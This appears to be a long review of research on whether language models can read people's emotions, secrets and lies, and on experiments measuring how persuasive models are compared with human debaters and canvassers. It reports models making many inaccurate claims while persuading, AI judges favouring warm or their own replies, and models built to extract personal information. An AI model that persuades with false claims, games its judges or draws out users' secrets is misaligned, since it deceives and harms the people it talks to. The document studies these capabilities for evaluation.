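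In the second part of their study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, after telling it the right answers to the questions it had missed. It wrote new stories, answer options and answer keys. Then 467 people each took an original test and its new version. The two were equally difficult, within the margin the team had set. They were not statistically equivalent on other measures, such as how clear and realistic people found the questions, but the differences were small. People's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46.

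This is better evidence of understanding than the 81%, because the models may have seen the STEU and STEM in training. Both tests date from 2008 and their questions are public. Remembering those questions would help less with writing new ones that people find equally hard. ChatGPT-4 also decided which answers to its new questions were right. If its choices had been odd, people would probably have scored much lower on its tests than on the originals.

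### The limits of multiple choice

A high score on these tests is good evidence that a model knows which emotions usually follow from which situations, and which responses usually help. It is much weaker evidence that the model would notice an emotion unprompted. The test questions list the possible emotions, so the model knows there is one to find. In a real conversation, a user might mention still cooking leek soup for two without asking anyone to name their feelings. A story written for a test also includes the details needed to answer it. In a post about their study, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Schlegel's team acknowledge that it is unclear how well models perform in messy real conversations. They add that the tests came from Australia and Switzerland, and that an emotionally intelligent response in one culture may be inappropriate in another.

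The same post argues that models can be more consistent than people, who often understand others less well than they could because they are tired or because the truth would be uncomfortable, while a model can perform at its best in every conversation. This seems too optimistic, because models don't get tired but can still fail to use what they know. Llama-3.1-8B, as described earlier, identified what characters knew almost perfectly and then mispredicted what those characters would do.

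Scores near the top are also weak evidence of which model is better, because some test answers are disputable, as described earlier. Harder tests avoid this problem only if their answer keys are sound.

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test called FACET, with 480 expert-written items in Chinese and English. On the parts with right answers, the best of nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 64% in Chinese and 57% in English. Models did worst at recognising emotions that a character feels but doesn't openly show. No model got more than 38% of these right in English.

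One hidden-emotion item shows how much a model's score can depend on the answer key. A senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt a sense of grievance, but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues think the models mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt, but a person in that position could easily feel both.

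All nine models scored lower on hidden emotions in English than in Chinese. GPT-5, for example, scored 32% in English and 58% in Chinese. A likely explanation is that some of the hints or emotion labels were lost in translation, since it would be surprising if models from American companies understood hidden emotions so much better in Chinese. The English scores therefore probably exaggerate how badly models read hidden emotions, although even in Chinese the models did worse on hidden emotions than on open ones.

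FACET also tests whether models can recognise psychological crises, and they tended to overestimate the danger. For example, several gave a raised risk rating to a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday. For a support service, this error is safer than missing a crisis, but the models still misread the user.

### Can a model score on sharing feelings?

Leading models match or beat many groups of people on tests of understanding emotions, but Williams and Rosman found that models scored far below people on affective empathy. GPT-4o had the highest score of any model on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, at 14. The psychology undergraduates scored about 45, and even a group of adolescents with behavioural problems averaged 41.

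The models' scores look very odd given how the questionnaire works. It has 16 statements about how often the respondent feels or does something, and each answer earns between zero and four points. Half the statements express concern for others, and the other half express indifference and are scored in reverse. Anyone who gives the same answer to all 16 therefore gets 32 points, whether that answer is "never" or "always". To earn a true zero, a model would have to claim complete indifference on every statement. Five of the eleven models scored zero, including both models from the French company Mistral. They may have done so without being callous, either by declining to answer because they have no feelings, with each refusal counted as zero, or by failing to follow the format.

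Such a questionnaire is useful for people because their answers have some connection to their inner state and behaviour. Nobody has established either connection for language models. A developer could train a model to describe itself as warm and compassionate, which would raise its score without changing how it treats a lonely user. Therefore, neither the low scores nor a high one would be good evidence of whether a model has something that restrains people. A more useful test would check whether a model's answers predict its behaviour, for example whether it refuses an instruction to exploit someone's distress.

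### EQ-Bench and the move to open conversation

Paech (2023) introduced EQ-Bench, a test designed for language models. The model reads a dialogue and predicts how intensely a character feels each of several emotions. Rating intensity leaves less room for lucky guesses than choosing between five words, but the answer key depends more on one person's judgment, because Paech chose the reference ratings himself. The test separated models well with only 60 questions.

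The test may not have measured a distinct skill, however. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a large exam covering school and university subjects. A correlation that high could mean either that general ability brings emotional understanding with it or that the test mostly rewarded careful reading and following instructions.

In the third version of EQ-Bench, from 2025, the model plays a part in a difficult scene, such as a dispute between partners or a conflict at work. Before replying, it has to write down what it and the other people are thinking and feeling. In other tasks, it analyses a transcript. There are 45 scenarios, most of them three turns long, and no list of right answers. Another AI model, by default Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, judges the results.

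The judge can either mark a single transcript against a set of criteria or compare two models' transcripts of the same scene and choose a winner. The comparisons produce an Elo rating, a type of score borrowed from chess, in which a player gains points by beating others. Comparisons separate the best models more clearly than marks do, but an Elo rating only measures how a model performs relative to the others in the pool, not how well any of them understands people.

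The LLM Stats *EQ-Bench* page gives xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, released in late 2025, a rating of 1586, and Grok 4.1 without extended reasoning 1585. Reasoning made almost no difference here, although it made a large difference on the strict belief-tracking tests. The page lists no models from other companies, so these ratings don't show how Grok compares with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

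### People and models in supportive conversation

*HEART* (2026) compares how well models and people give emotional support. It uses 300 text conversations in which someone describes a problem, such as grief or exhaustion from parenting. Sixteen models wrote the supporter's next message, as did people from a pool of 12, with three responding to each conversation. Raters then saw two replies without knowing who had written them and chose the one that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically.

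Raters comparing a model's reply with a person's preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8% of the time. The rest were ties. Eight of the 16 models ranked above the best human writer in the overall Elo table. However, the 12 human writers may not represent good human supporters in general. Hippocratic AI, which led the study, makes the model that came second.

The human writers used a wider mix of strategies, such as asking questions, naming an emotion or offering another way to see the problem, while models relied more on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. In the 20 conversations where the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or resistant to help, human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary. Models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked elsewhere. Models that had beaten the average person in ordinary conversations only matched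 the average person in these, although 20 conversations are too few for a precise comparison.

The raters were onlookers, so HEART measures how supportive a message sounds to someone who is not in distress. A slightly awkward reply that raises a hard truth might lose the comparison but help the person more. People may also prefer a reply that flatters them or feeds a grievance even when it helps them less, and that preference matters for manipulation.

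FACET also compared replies in emotional conversations, but it ranked two of the same models very differently from HEART. In HEART, GPT-5 ranked first and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 fifth. On FACET in English, Kimi K2 ranked first and GPT-5 eighth out of nine. GPT-5 won only 1.4% of the direct contests between the two that did not end in a draw. Kimi K2 ranked higher even though it was worse than GPT-5 at recognising emotions.

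Both studies found the same main weakness in GPT-5. Of HEART's five criteria, it scored lowest on sounding like a thoughtful human, and on FACET it ranked last for naturalness in both languages. In one FACET conversation, a woman has prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered several ways to raise the matter with him. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, dwelt on how he could remember a colleague's wife's birthday but forget their anniversary. Lv and colleagues consider Doubao's reply more empathic. HEART's criteria give credit for a concrete next step, so GPT-5's habit of suggesting what to do may raise its score there and lower it on FACET. Neither ranking shows which reply would leave the woman better off.

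### What AI judges reward

HEART's design lets researchers check AI judges against people. Across 1,125 comparisons, judges based on GPT, Claude and Gemini models agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (79.5%). In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues test whether models behave in ways that support users' wellbeing, and the majority of experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

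Agreement between the AI judges and people fell to 61.3% on HEART's ambiguous conversations, where human raters were divided. When the AI judges disagreed with people, they more often favoured warm but generic replies, such as "that sounds really tough", a bias that the averages don't show. Using several judges may not fix this. The three AI judges agreed with each other about 86% of the time, more than they agreed with people, so they probably share some preferences.

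Length can also mislead a judge, because a longer reply has more room for insight and sympathy. EQ-Bench reduces this advantage by cutting long answers when comparing transcripts, although the separate marks are usually based on the full text. It also leaves warmth scores out of the model's Elo rating, but it does count "demonstrated empathy", and a judge could easily mistake a warm tone for empathy.

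Judges may favour their own writing as well. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures this bias by comparing a judge's marks for its own answers with independent judgments of their quality, so that a deserved high mark doesn't count as bias. It identifies writing style as one influence on the bias. In an example from EQ-Bench's documentation, Mistral Medium 3 judges itself against an older model, Mistral Large, and ranks itself first. It may well be the better model, but a ranking by a single judge can't rule out favouritism.

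Of these biases, the preference for warmth is the most worrying for manipulation. Training models to win such comparisons may make them sound more caring without improving their ability to read people. People might then trust those models more than they should.

### Faces and voices

Text leaves out many of the cues people use to read one another. Williams and Rosman gave three models a 48-item test of recognising six emotions from photographs that show only a person's eyes. Random guessing would score about 17%.

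| Test-taker | Average | Best emotion | Worst emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | Sadness and surprise, 100% | Fear, 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% | Anger, 81% | Happiness, 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | Anger, 56% | Disgust and sadness, 25% |
| Master's students in Milan | 67% | Happiness, 70% | Disgust, 63% |

The models' results varied widely across the six emotions, unlike the students', which were even. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised anger better than the students did but almost never recognised happiness. GPT-4o's lead over the students was not statistically significant. All three models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

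Research on voices is newer and has produced fewer clear comparisons with people. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) tests models that take in speech as well as text. Models trained to speak generally gave more empathetic responses than models that could only write. When the models rated spoken replies, their ratings were similar to people's on overall quality but unreliable on finer points of vocal expression. *SpeechEQ* (2026) extends such testing to spoken conversations of several turns, in which a model has to use both the words and the tone of voice.

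A more basic objection to all these tests is that expressions are weak evidence of feelings. People smile out of politeness, frown when they concentrate and keep a steady voice when they are frightened. Customs about showing emotion also differ between cultures. Even when a model gives the expected label for a photograph, the person in it may have felt something else. European Union law bans some uses of emotion recognition, as a later section explains.

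Weak evidence can still be useful to a manipulator. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 callers are anxious, and a model detects an anxious tone in 60 of them but also in 180 of the others. Only a quarter of the callers it flags are anxious, so the flag would be a poor basis for decisions about any individual. But a flagged caller is two and a half times as likely to be anxious as the average caller, which could be enough to make a frightening sales pitch more profitable.

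### Comparisons across model generations

HEART has the most useful comparisons between generations, because it tests older and newer models from the same developers on the same conversations. The win rates in the table come from AI judges.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Elo rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 1496 → 1612 | 49% → 86% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1532 → 1541 | 59% → 63% |
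| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1478 → 1471 | 40% → 45% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Maverick | 1415 → 1441 | 24% → 28% |

Only OpenAI's models show a large improvement, and Google's newer model had a slightly lower Elo rating despite winning more often. General ability explains part of the pattern. Across 15 models, HEART ratings correlated at 0.70 with an index of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. There are clear exceptions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, which did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on HEART despite a much lower score on the index.

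The other tests provide less evidence of how models have changed across generations. Paech's 2023 results include a series of early OpenAI models, but the current version of EQ-Bench uses different tasks and a different scale, so its scores can't extend that series. The eleven models that Williams and Rosman tested on the STEU scored from 15% to 80%, but they came mostly from different developers and varied greatly in size. FACET covers one model per developer. None of these studies compares successive generations of a developer's models on faces or voices.

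## Inferring what real people feel, intend or conceal

Studies of real people can check a model's guesses more reliably than emotion tests, whose answer keys are disputable. Before the model sees anything, researchers can record a fact, such as whether someone holds a particular secret or whether two people have met before. They can then mark the model's guess against that fact without deciding how a typical person would feel.

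### Games with a hidden fact

The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers two years of the institute's experiments, including a detective game. One person, the target, has one private fact and is told either to answer honestly or to lie. Other people and AI models read the conversation afterwards and guess the fact. The right answer is the same however convincingly the target lied, and whether or not they followed the instruction.

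The game produced 5,060 conversations. People guessed correctly 53% of the time, and the best of 35 models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so about 57% of the time. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, reached up to 74% after fine-tuning, meaning extra training on a particular task.

Whether 53% is a good score depends on how many facts the target might have held. If there were two equally likely possibilities, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people would have learned almost nothing from the conversations. If there were four, guessing would be right 25% of the time, and both people and models would have inferred a good deal. The ranking of people, general models and fine-tuned models is the same in either case.

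The 35 general models came out between mid-2024 and late 2026, and the best of them beat people by only about four points. Over roughly the same period, scores rose steeply on FANToM's strict measure, which tests how well models track who knows what in a written conversation. That improvement evidently hasn't given models a large lead over people in uncovering what a real person hides. A lack of clues can't fully explain the small lead, because the fine-tuned models found clues that both people and the general models missed.

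In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and Vats (2026) studied the party game Mafia, in which a few players are secretly mafia and the group tries to identify them through discussion. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, read game transcripts with the roles removed and tried to identify the mafia. It was more accurate on 28 games between people than on 35 games between copies of GPT-4o. Kao and Vats conclude that the models deceived better than the people did. But GPT-4o may instead write in much the same style whatever its role, which would make its mafia players harder to spot without any special skill at lying.

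Intentions are harder to check than secrets because people can change their minds. Researchers can instead predict what someone will do and then watch. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) tested ROTE, a method that uses a language model to represent another player's behaviour as computer code. In a game called Construction, ROTE predicted repetitive behaviour better than people did, while people were better at predicting players who were pursuing a goal. The forecasts of forum posters' reactions that Zamani and colleagues collected showed a similar pattern. Predicting repetitive behaviour is still useful. For example, a betting company has little need to know why a customer gives in to the urge to bet if it knows when they usually do.

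### Lies and hidden dislikes

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies automatically from written or transcribed statements. The pooled accuracy of 3,653 classifiers, programs that label each statement as true or false, was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Unaided people, including professionals, often do no better than chance, and methods that use trained people to code a statement's features by hand reach about 70%. Loconte and colleagues infer that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%, which current research methods are unlikely to raise.

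Large language models scored 1.2 percentage points below simple statistical classifiers, while smaller language models such as BERT scored 3.5 points above them. Loconte and colleagues suggest this is because researchers usually fine-tune the smaller models on labelled statements but only prompt the large ones. Their literature search ended in March 2025, so the comparison includes none of the leading models of 2026.

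Only 12% of the 289 reports also used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. Others relied on court decisions or on readers' impressions to decide which statements were true. A classifier trained on readers' impressions learns what people find suspicious, and people are poor judges of lies. Correct labels don't ensure that a classifier learns to detect lies either. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a classifier could score well by telling the two groups of writers apart.

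Classifiers that rely on such shortcuts should do worse on new material, and testing on a different dataset did lower accuracy by 4.7 points on average. That drop is as large as the gap between the smaller language models and the large ones. In some earlier studies, classifiers trained on lies about opinions did no better than chance at detecting lies about intentions.

*Lie detection and language models*, by a blogger who writes as Philosophy bear (2026), reported up to 94% accuracy on a narrower problem. The data came from a 2017 project at Miami University in which 80 people each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending the opposite. Each person therefore made two statements claiming to like someone and two claiming to dislike someone, with one true and one false in each pair. Observers who watched videos of the statements judged 51.8% of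 them correctly.

Philosophy bear worked from transcripts. A small open-weight model, Ministral-3-8B, processed each one, and a simple statistical formula learned to predict from the model's internal activity whether the speaker was being honest. The formula was always tested on statements left out of its training. Accuracy rose as it received more information about the speaker:

| Information available | Correct | Accuracy |
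|---|---|---|
| One statement | 238 of 318 statements | 74.8% |
| Two statements making the same kind of claim, one true and one false | 139 of 159 pairs | 87.4% |
| The same two, plus the speaker's other two with their truth labels | 149 of 158 pairs | 94.3% |

The first row is the fair comparison with the human observers and with most of the research that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, and it falls within the review's 70–75% range. The second task is easier because the formula only has to choose the more suspicious of two statements. In the standard statistical model, a classifier that gets 75% of single statements right would get about 83% of pairs right without reading the speaker any better. The remaining improvement probably comes from comparing a speaker with themselves, which cancels out personal habits of speech. Philosophy bear calls the 94% provisional because information about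 the answers may have leaked into the training data.

The method also seems to detect feelings rather than lies. If lying itself changed people's descriptions in a consistent way, the pattern that separates false from true claims of liking should also separate false from true claims of dislike. Philosophy bear found that the two patterns were unrelated or even slightly opposed. The formula apparently picks up warmth or coldness towards the person described, so a claim of affection in a cold description is probably false. It wouldn't help expose a false alibi, where the speaker needn't have any feelings about the subject. But a manipulator might gain more from learning that someone secretly resents their brother than from catching them in a lie about where they were last Tuesday.

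### Hidden ability or new learning

Philosophy bear also gave the pairs to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a leading 2026 model, and asked it which statements were true. It got 69% of the pairs right, compared with 87% for the formula applied to the much smaller Ministral. The gap was similar in the detective game, where the best general model scored 57% and the best fine-tuned one scored 74%.

One explanation is that general models already have the ability but don't use it when asked. De Haan and colleagues suggested something similar about reasoning models. The Ministral result gives this some support, because Philosophy bear didn't retrain the model, so the information the formula used was already in the model's internal activity.

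But that activity represents almost everything about a text, including its length, vocabulary and hesitations. The formula learned which of these features mattered from hundreds of labelled statements, which ChatGPT did not have. Fine-tuning can likewise teach a model the habits of one group of players in one game, just as practice on FANToM's format taught the patterns of that test. If this second explanation is right, the gap comes from new and rather narrow learning.

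An experimenter could test whether the model already had the ability or learned it from fine-tuning by varying the amount of training and then changing the game. If a few dozen examples were enough, and the fine-tuned model also did well in a different game with different players, it probably had most of the ability beforehand. If it needed thousands of examples and fell back to 57% in the new game, it had mainly learned the first game.

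Under either explanation, a developer who tests a model only by asking it questions could underestimate what others can get out of it. The detective game suggests that someone with suitable records could fine-tune an open-weight model to read people better than the leading commercial models, and could run it where no provider monitors its use. Getting suitable records may be the main obstacle, because a sales company, for example, knows which callers bought something but seldom knows which were lonely or frightened.

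### Friends or strangers

*FriendBench* tests whether models can tell if two people already know each other. It uses recordings of 96 pairs, half of whom had met before. Every pair plays the same ice-breaker, discussing a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so an observer has to judge from how they talk and behave.

The researchers cut one 20-second clip from each conversation and presented it as a transcript, audio, or video with audio. They tested 26 models: nine on text, twelve on audio and only five on video. About 90 people rated the clips in each format, and each person saw 32 pairs. The table also gives the majority vote of everyone who rated a clip.

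| Format | Average person | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

With only 96 pairs, none of the differences between the best model and the majority vote is statistically reliable. Only three models did reliably better than guessing, all of them Google's and none of them text models. People did better when they could see the pair as well as hear them, but the best models did not, which fits the uneven results on photographs of eyes in the previous section.

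The models also made different mistakes from people. The best video model, a version of Gemini, correctly identified 44 of the 48 pairs of strangers but only 20 of the 48 pairs who knew each other. People identified both kinds of pair about equally well. Other models had the opposite bias, and Mistral's audio model classified every pair as knowing each other. These biases vary too much between models to come from a shared, accurate estimate that strangers are more common.

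Such a bias can hide part of what a model perceives. *FriendBench* separates bias from perception with signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer tells two cases apart regardless of which answer they prefer. By this measure, the best video model was nearly as good as the majority vote. If it needed less evidence before answering "familiar", its accuracy would rise from 67% to about 71% without any improvement in perception. Some of the gap between general and fine-tuned models in the detective game could have the same cause, since training on labelled examples also teaches a model how often each answer is right.

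Raters who considered themselves more socially intelligent were no more accurate with audio or video, and accuracy varied six to seven times as much between pairs as between raters. Models and people also tended to be less accurate on the same pairs. Some people are hard to read in 20 seconds, and a longer conversation may help an observer more than a better theory would.

### Personality and private details

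Psychologists were inferring personality from text long before chatbots existed. James Pennebaker and colleagues developed Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotional language. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026), a meta-analysis covering more than 85,000 people found that these categories explained about 5% of the variation in psychological measures. With a signal this weak, someone guessing whether a person was above or below average on a trait would be right about 57% of the time.

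Companies now promise far more. In November 2026 the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, a model that builds psychological profiles from interviews, emails and calls, and claimed it was 90% accurate. The company says its research involved more than 7,000 participants and that psychologists annotated over 35 million words. The meaning of the 90% figure depends on where the right answers came from. If they came from psychologists' annotations, it would mean that the model usually judges people as psychologists do, but both could be wrong about the person. A stronger test would compare the model's predictions with what people later did.

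Private attributes such as age, income or home town are easier to verify than personality because they are matters of fact. Users can also reveal them unintentionally. For example, a question about school catchment areas suggests a young family. By 2024 Tömekçe and colleagues were studying whether models could infer private attributes from images as well. *Beyond PII* (2025) examines how users try to estimate and limit what a model can infer from their words. Removing names and addresses offers little protection if the rest of the message reveals the same facts.

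A chatbot may not need to infer a secret if it can get the person to disclose it. Readers in the detective game had only a finished conversation, whereas a chatbot can choose its next question. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, describes games in which 16,000 people talked to a partner and had an incentive to withhold information if the partner was an AI. Gausen called the models "superhuman" at extracting secrets, but the talk doesn't give the scores. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) is about chatbots built to extract such information. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but a four-point lead in reading finished conversations may understate what a model can learn about someone who is talking to it.

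## Experiments on whether newer models persuade more

Correctly inferring someone's feelings or plans is only the first step in influencing them. Persuasion experiments measure the last step by checking whether people's opinions or choices change. Gausen regards randomised trials with people as the best way to measure this, because an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already believed and the setting. An AI judge can rate how persuasive a message looks, but it can't show that the message changed anyone's mind.

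### How a persuasion experiment works

In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign them to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group, which might chat with an AI about a non-political topic. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

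Suppose 1,000 people discuss free bus travel with a model that argues for it, and another 1,000, the control group, chat with the model about gardening. Both groups start with an average rating of 40 for free bus travel. The first group ends at 53 and the control group at 43, so the effect is 13 points minus 3, or 10 points. The 3 points are subtracted because they would have come without any persuasion, perhaps because people thought harder about the question the second time.

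An effect of 10 points is an average. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50 and the rest not at all, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Some researchers instead measure the share of people who support a policy, and a 10-point rise in that share is a different result.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. The experiments took place between December 2024 and May 2025, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much several changes added to the persuasive effect.

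| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, not reliably above zero |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

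The two rows on open models concern post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. In one method, the model was trained to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, it drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion, chose one. This selection raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models less, adding 0.63 points on average.

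The team also gave models one of eight instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Two strategies that depend on understanding the other person did worse than the simple instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out and listens to the person's views, and moral reframing, which connects a policy to the person's values.

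Personalisation had little effect. In the first experiment, models saw the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In the later two, the researchers also used details such as age, education and political party, either to train the models or to choose their replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

### Information density and accuracy

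Hackenburg and colleagues think most of these changes work by altering how much information a model provides. They counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point rise in persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

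More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the model had to use facts. In one experiment, more than 30% of the claims made by GPT-4.5, a much larger model, were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the older GPT-3.5. In the 500 conversations that the team expected to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

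The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. False claims therefore seem to persuade about as well as true ones. El-Sayed and colleagues define misrepresenting facts as a form of manipulation, and a model can do it without knowing anything about the listener.

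### Newer, larger or differently trained

A new release usually differs from the previous one in both size and post-training. If it persuades more people, the comparison alone can't show which change was responsible. This matters for forecasts because training a larger model requires expensive computing power, while a small group can copy a post-training method.

To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training. Each tenfold increase in computing power then added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points, with a plausible range of −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o (11.76 points) was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), although outside estimates put both at several times its size.

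The two versions of GPT-4o are the clearest case, because they were probably the same size and the researchers tested them side by side. OpenAI changed the post-training in the seven months between them, and the later version was 3.50 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same gain from size alone. The later version was also about 12.5 points less accurate, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which part of the new training had these effects.

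Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) also kept model size constant in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost much of its tendency to refuse requests, and trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories until it would follow instructions to persuade. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. The 835 American participants read either a neutral text or texts from GPT-4 or one of these three versions. Training on persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained version, and the last stage added almost nothing.

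This seems to contradict the finding that imitating persuasive conversations barely helps. But a model trained on conspiracy websites probably writes poor arguments, so good examples could improve it much more than they would improve a competent chatbot. The experiment also found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with most other research. The experiment is better evidence that training can change a model's persuasiveness without changing its size than it is evidence of how persuasive any particular model is.

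### Mixed results against human persuaders

Researchers often compare how persuasive models and people are, and the results depend heavily on the set-up. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But the individual results varied far more than chance would explain.

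No single factor reliably explained this variation. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, they found that models did better in conversations than in single messages (by 0.49 standard deviations), better on health than on politics (by 0.22), and that GPT-4 models did better than Claude 3 models (by 0.24).

The same analysis ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models by 0.22 standard deviations, the opposite of what one would expect if each generation were more persuasive than the last. I would not read much into that ranking.

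All five results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, with two results in each, so separating the effect of the model from that of the format depends on four results. Fitting five factors to 12 results can also produce strong patterns by chance.

When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in date order, the average moved from slightly favouring people to slightly favouring models. They warn that the shift may reflect changes in how researchers use models, since later studies relied more on conversation. In the levers study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

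### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Most early comparisons used ordinary people as the human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, recruited much stronger persuaders: competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Both groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

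The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues, which the debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them best. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and were told to provide information. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
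| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their gain of about one point in persuasion was too small to rule out chance. The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9.

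In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The AI, which had instructions to explain what donations achieve, raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. This is stronger evidence than a change on a rating scale because people gave up real money. However, Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble ordinary donations.

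Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Holding the AI to human speed

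The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI persuaders to about 55 words per message and made them wait about 92 seconds before replying. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated zero, and the true difference was probably less than two points in either direction.

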